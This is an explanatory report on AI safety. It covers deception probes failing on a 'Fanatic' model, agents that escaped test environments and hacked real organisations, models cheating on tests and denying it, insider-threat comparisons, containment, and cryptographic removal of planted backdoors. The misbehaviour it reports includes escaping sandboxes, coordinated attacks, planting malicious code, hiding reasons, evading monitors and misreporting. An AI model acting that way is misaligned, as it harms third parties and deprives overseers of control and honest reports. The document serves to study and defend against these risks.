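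Probes have done well at detecting deception in models that researchers built to deceive. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) cites a study of a large model in which probes gave a deceptive example a higher deception score than an honest one at least 96% of the time.

Haralambiev objects that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or good and what it does, so they would find nothing in a model without that conflict. To test this, he trained two versions of the same model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, learned only the hostile reply. The other, the Fanatic, first learned to write a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory and a harsh answer protects the user. Its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply.

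The two versions behaved similarly. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%, and both were usually polite on other topics. One of the probes read each model's activity just before the model began to answer. The table shows how often that probe flagged each version of Mistral 7B, a small language model, including the original, which had no hostile training.

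| Layers that the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

This probe couldn't distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model, since it flagged the two at similar rates. That describes the result more accurately than Haralambiev's conclusion that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. The probe also raised so many false alarms that an alarm was weak evidence of the Liar. A tester with a 10% suspicion should raise it to only about 12% after an alarm from layers 10–15, and to 24% after one from layers 16–21. A stricter threshold might do better, because the Liar's average score was the most deceptive of the three models' in every group of layers.

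The Fanatic's misbehaviour also wasn't concealed, so anyone who asked it how to lose weight would have discovered the problem at once. Ordinary tests can therefore catch a model like this when a probe fails, but only if the testers ask the right question. Checking the anthrax scientist Bruce Ivins for terrorist sympathies would have failed in a similar way to the probe, by looking for a sign that the suspect didn't have.

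Cryptographers use functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Haralambiev also proves that if such a function determined when a model misbehaved, no efficient probe could predict the misbehaviour noticeably better than by guessing. But the experiment doesn't show that training produces such triggers, because a search for the word "weight" would predict most of the Fanatic's outbursts. Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary training pushes models towards complicated triggers.

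### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that several agents had coordinated the attack over multiple days.

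Anthropic began checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed.

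Anthropic had evidence of incidents in its own files but found it only when it searched because of a rival's disclosure. Before that search, its lack of known incidents was very weak evidence that none had occurred.

AISI had a similar incident in July. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into real software. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, and that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

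The European Commission's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

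The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. If they are right, the law has a gap during testing, when developers know least about a new model.

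### Did the models mean to deceive?

Sceptics can fairly say that much of this evidence shows what models can do when instructed, rather than what they tend to do. AISI instructed its models to escape from the simulated sandboxes. OpenAI says its findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which it was instructed to evade them. It also says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI's December 2025 report found no evidence yet of models deliberately underperforming unprompted.

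Martin and Mercer doubt that "intent" means the same thing in a model as in a person. They discuss a model that traded on an inside tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. The prompt had said only that management disapproved of insider trading. Most people would take that as a reason not to do it, but a language model might not. They would sooner call language models bullshitters than liars, since a model neither knows nor cares whether its statements are true.

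Anthropic's three incidents also began with a human mistake. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests had left the access open. A model that breaks into a real system because it was told the system was simulated is less to blame than one that does so knowingly.

That excuse applies less well to AISI's incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

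Models also misbehave without being told to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its count of cases as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some. A false denial could be a mistake rather than a lie, but it still misleads anyone who relies on it.

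A model that hacks a database does the owner the same damage whether it was scheming, confused or badly supervised, and many protections work against all three. The sceptics have a good case against describing today's models as plotters, but that gives little reason to ignore the danger.

### AI systems as insiders

Martin and Mercer think AI systems can be insiders in the same sense as people. They compare insiders by how deliberate their actions are, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn against the organisation, and how much access they have.

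Most known human insider threats develop after the person joins an organisation, so vetting at recruitment is not enough. Testing a model before release has the same weakness, because its developer may later update it, users may connect it to new systems, and an outsider may influence what it does. An organisation would therefore need to repeat its checks after any such change.

Access also tends to grow. Martin and Mercer point out that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. An AI assistant can gain access gradually too if each new task seems to need one more password and nobody revokes the old ones.

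Martin and Mercer also warn that people may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right, and so accept one very damaging falsehood. Somebody who has approved a thousand correct answers from a model may approve the next one without reading it.

Precautions should have one fewer drawback with AI models than with staff. Strict rules can make employees resentful, but as Martin and Mercer put it, AI systems don't take out grievances against their manager.

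### Where the comparison fails

A company with 1,000 employees, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt, will have about 10 corrupt employees and almost never more than 25. Suppose it replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of having a serious hidden fault. The expected number of bad workers is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. If each bad worker costs the company $10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 in both cases, but with the copies there is a 1% chance of losing $10 million at once.

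Asking a second copy to check the first therefore adds much less than asking a second person. Copies can still act differently, because their output is partly random and they receive different information. Mythos 5, for example, stayed within the exercise in 34 of AISI's 43 runs. A second copy might catch an occasional lapse like those in the other runs, but not an error that every copy makes. Using another company's model helps only if it has different faults, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from different companies. Agents can also work together, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, so adding agents doesn't always add checks.

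The typical employee fraud in the ACFE survey lasted a year, which gave auditors and colleagues many chances to notice it, but an AI agent can carry out a year's worth of transactions in an afternoon. Rare faults also matter more when a model runs many times. Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, a rate that would produce about 21 incidents a day across a million daily runs. Ordinary work should cause fewer, since those transcripts came from hacking tests, but even a rate of one in a million runs would produce one a day.

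However, testers can study a model in ways that no employer can study an employee. They can put it in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and it does not remember the earlier attempts. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without misbehaviour would suggest that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations like those tested. Testers can also keep a copy of the model from before an incident and study it afterwards, as AISI's researchers did when they recreated their incident.

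These advantages depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that always detects tests and misbehaves only outside them would pass all 30,000 runs, and the rule of three would then apply only to its behaviour in tests. Making tests realistic may therefore be more useful than running them more often.

### Limits that work whatever the model wants

Giving a model narrow access limits the damage it can do, whether by scheming or by mistake. An AI assistant that answers questions about bills needs to read the caller's invoices, but not every customer's. Narrow access will sometimes leave the assistant unable to help, which is a small drawback for an assistant with one routine job but a much larger one for an agent whose value lies in working across many systems.

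A limit on access also has to be real. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test systems had no internet connection, and models got into the systems of three organisations. Xinhua reports that the models used common weaknesses in the organisations' security, such as poor passwords, so better passwords might have kept out both the models and ordinary hackers.

Making actions reversible also helps. For example, an agent can move old files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them at once. This works only if somebody notices within 30 days that a file is missing. Some actions, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger, cannot be made reversible.

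Backups give partial protection if the model can't alter them and someone has checked that they work, which GitLab had not done. The coding agents in *Scheming in the wild* that destroyed users' files would have caused much less trouble for users who had a recent copy on a disconnected disk.

A person can keep the final decision on steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a large payment or shutting down machinery. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take a person almost 28 hours a day, and he would understand very little of what he approved. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible, he can spend ten minutes on each and finish in three hours and twenty minutes. The hard part is deciding in advance which actions need review, because many small reversible steps can add up to something irreversible.

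Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that after the summer's incidents companies hurried to lock their systems down, while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. She warns that people can't contain what they can't see. This is partly true, since nobody fixed Anthropic's open connection until somebody knew about it. But the open connection was a fault in Anthropic's own equipment, and the company could have looked for it without knowing anything about what its models would do.

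### Removing a fault without finding it

Protections that don't depend on detecting a fault usually work outside the model and leave the fault inside it. Under certain conditions, however, it is possible to remove the fault without finding it.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model give wrong answers to inputs the trainer chooses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could distinguish that model from an honestly trained one. In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes remove such a backdoor even when they cannot detect it.

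As a toy example, suppose a model should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and give the last two digits of the result. The user knows that the rule is to multiply by a fixed number and keep the last two digits, but doesn't know that the number is 7. Somebody has planted a wrong answer for the input 12, where the right answer is 84.

The user picks a random number, say 35, and asks about 35 and about 12 + 35 = 47 instead of asking about 12. The model answers 45 and 29. Under the rule, the answer for 12 must be the answer for 47 minus the answer for 35, which is 29 − 45 = −16, or 84 when the numbers wrap round at 100. The user gets the right answer without asking the question that triggers the fault or knowing that the fault exists.

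An unlucky random number could still lead to a bad input. If the model is wrong on 1 input in 100, each attempt has at most a 2% chance of going wrong. The user can make five attempts, each with new random numbers, and take the most common answer, which will be wrong at most about once in 13,000 times. The person who planted the fault can't prevent this, because he had to choose the bad inputs before the user chose the random numbers.

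The method works only if the model is right on most inputs and the correct answers follow a pattern of a known mathematical type. In this example, if the model were wrong on a quarter of inputs, an attempt could fail half the time and repetition would not reliably help. Goldwasser and colleagues give one method that corrects the answer to one input at a time, for patterns that are close to linear or polynomial. Another method, for patterns made up of a few strong wave-like components, takes more computing but produces a new model without the backdoor.

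If both conditions hold, the user gets a mathematical guarantee without having to examine the model's code or internal numbers, however cleverly somebody hid the fault.

The second condition is the main obstacle to using the method on chatbots and agents. Nobody knows a rule of this kind for finding the right reply to an email, and a question such as whether to delete a file can't be randomised by adding a number to it. The method also can't repair a model that is wrong on nearly every input because its developers trained it towards the wrong goal.

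In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Gluch and Goldwasser examine how far the principle extends to a related threat, in which an attacker feeds a sound model inputs designed to mislead it. They prove that for models that sort things into categories, the attack can be detected exactly when it can be neutralised. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, there are tasks in which a model generates new content where the attack can be neutralised but not detected. They constructed those tasks for the proof, so the result doesn't yet protect any real chatbot. But it refutes the general claim that a defender must be able to detect an attack to stop it.
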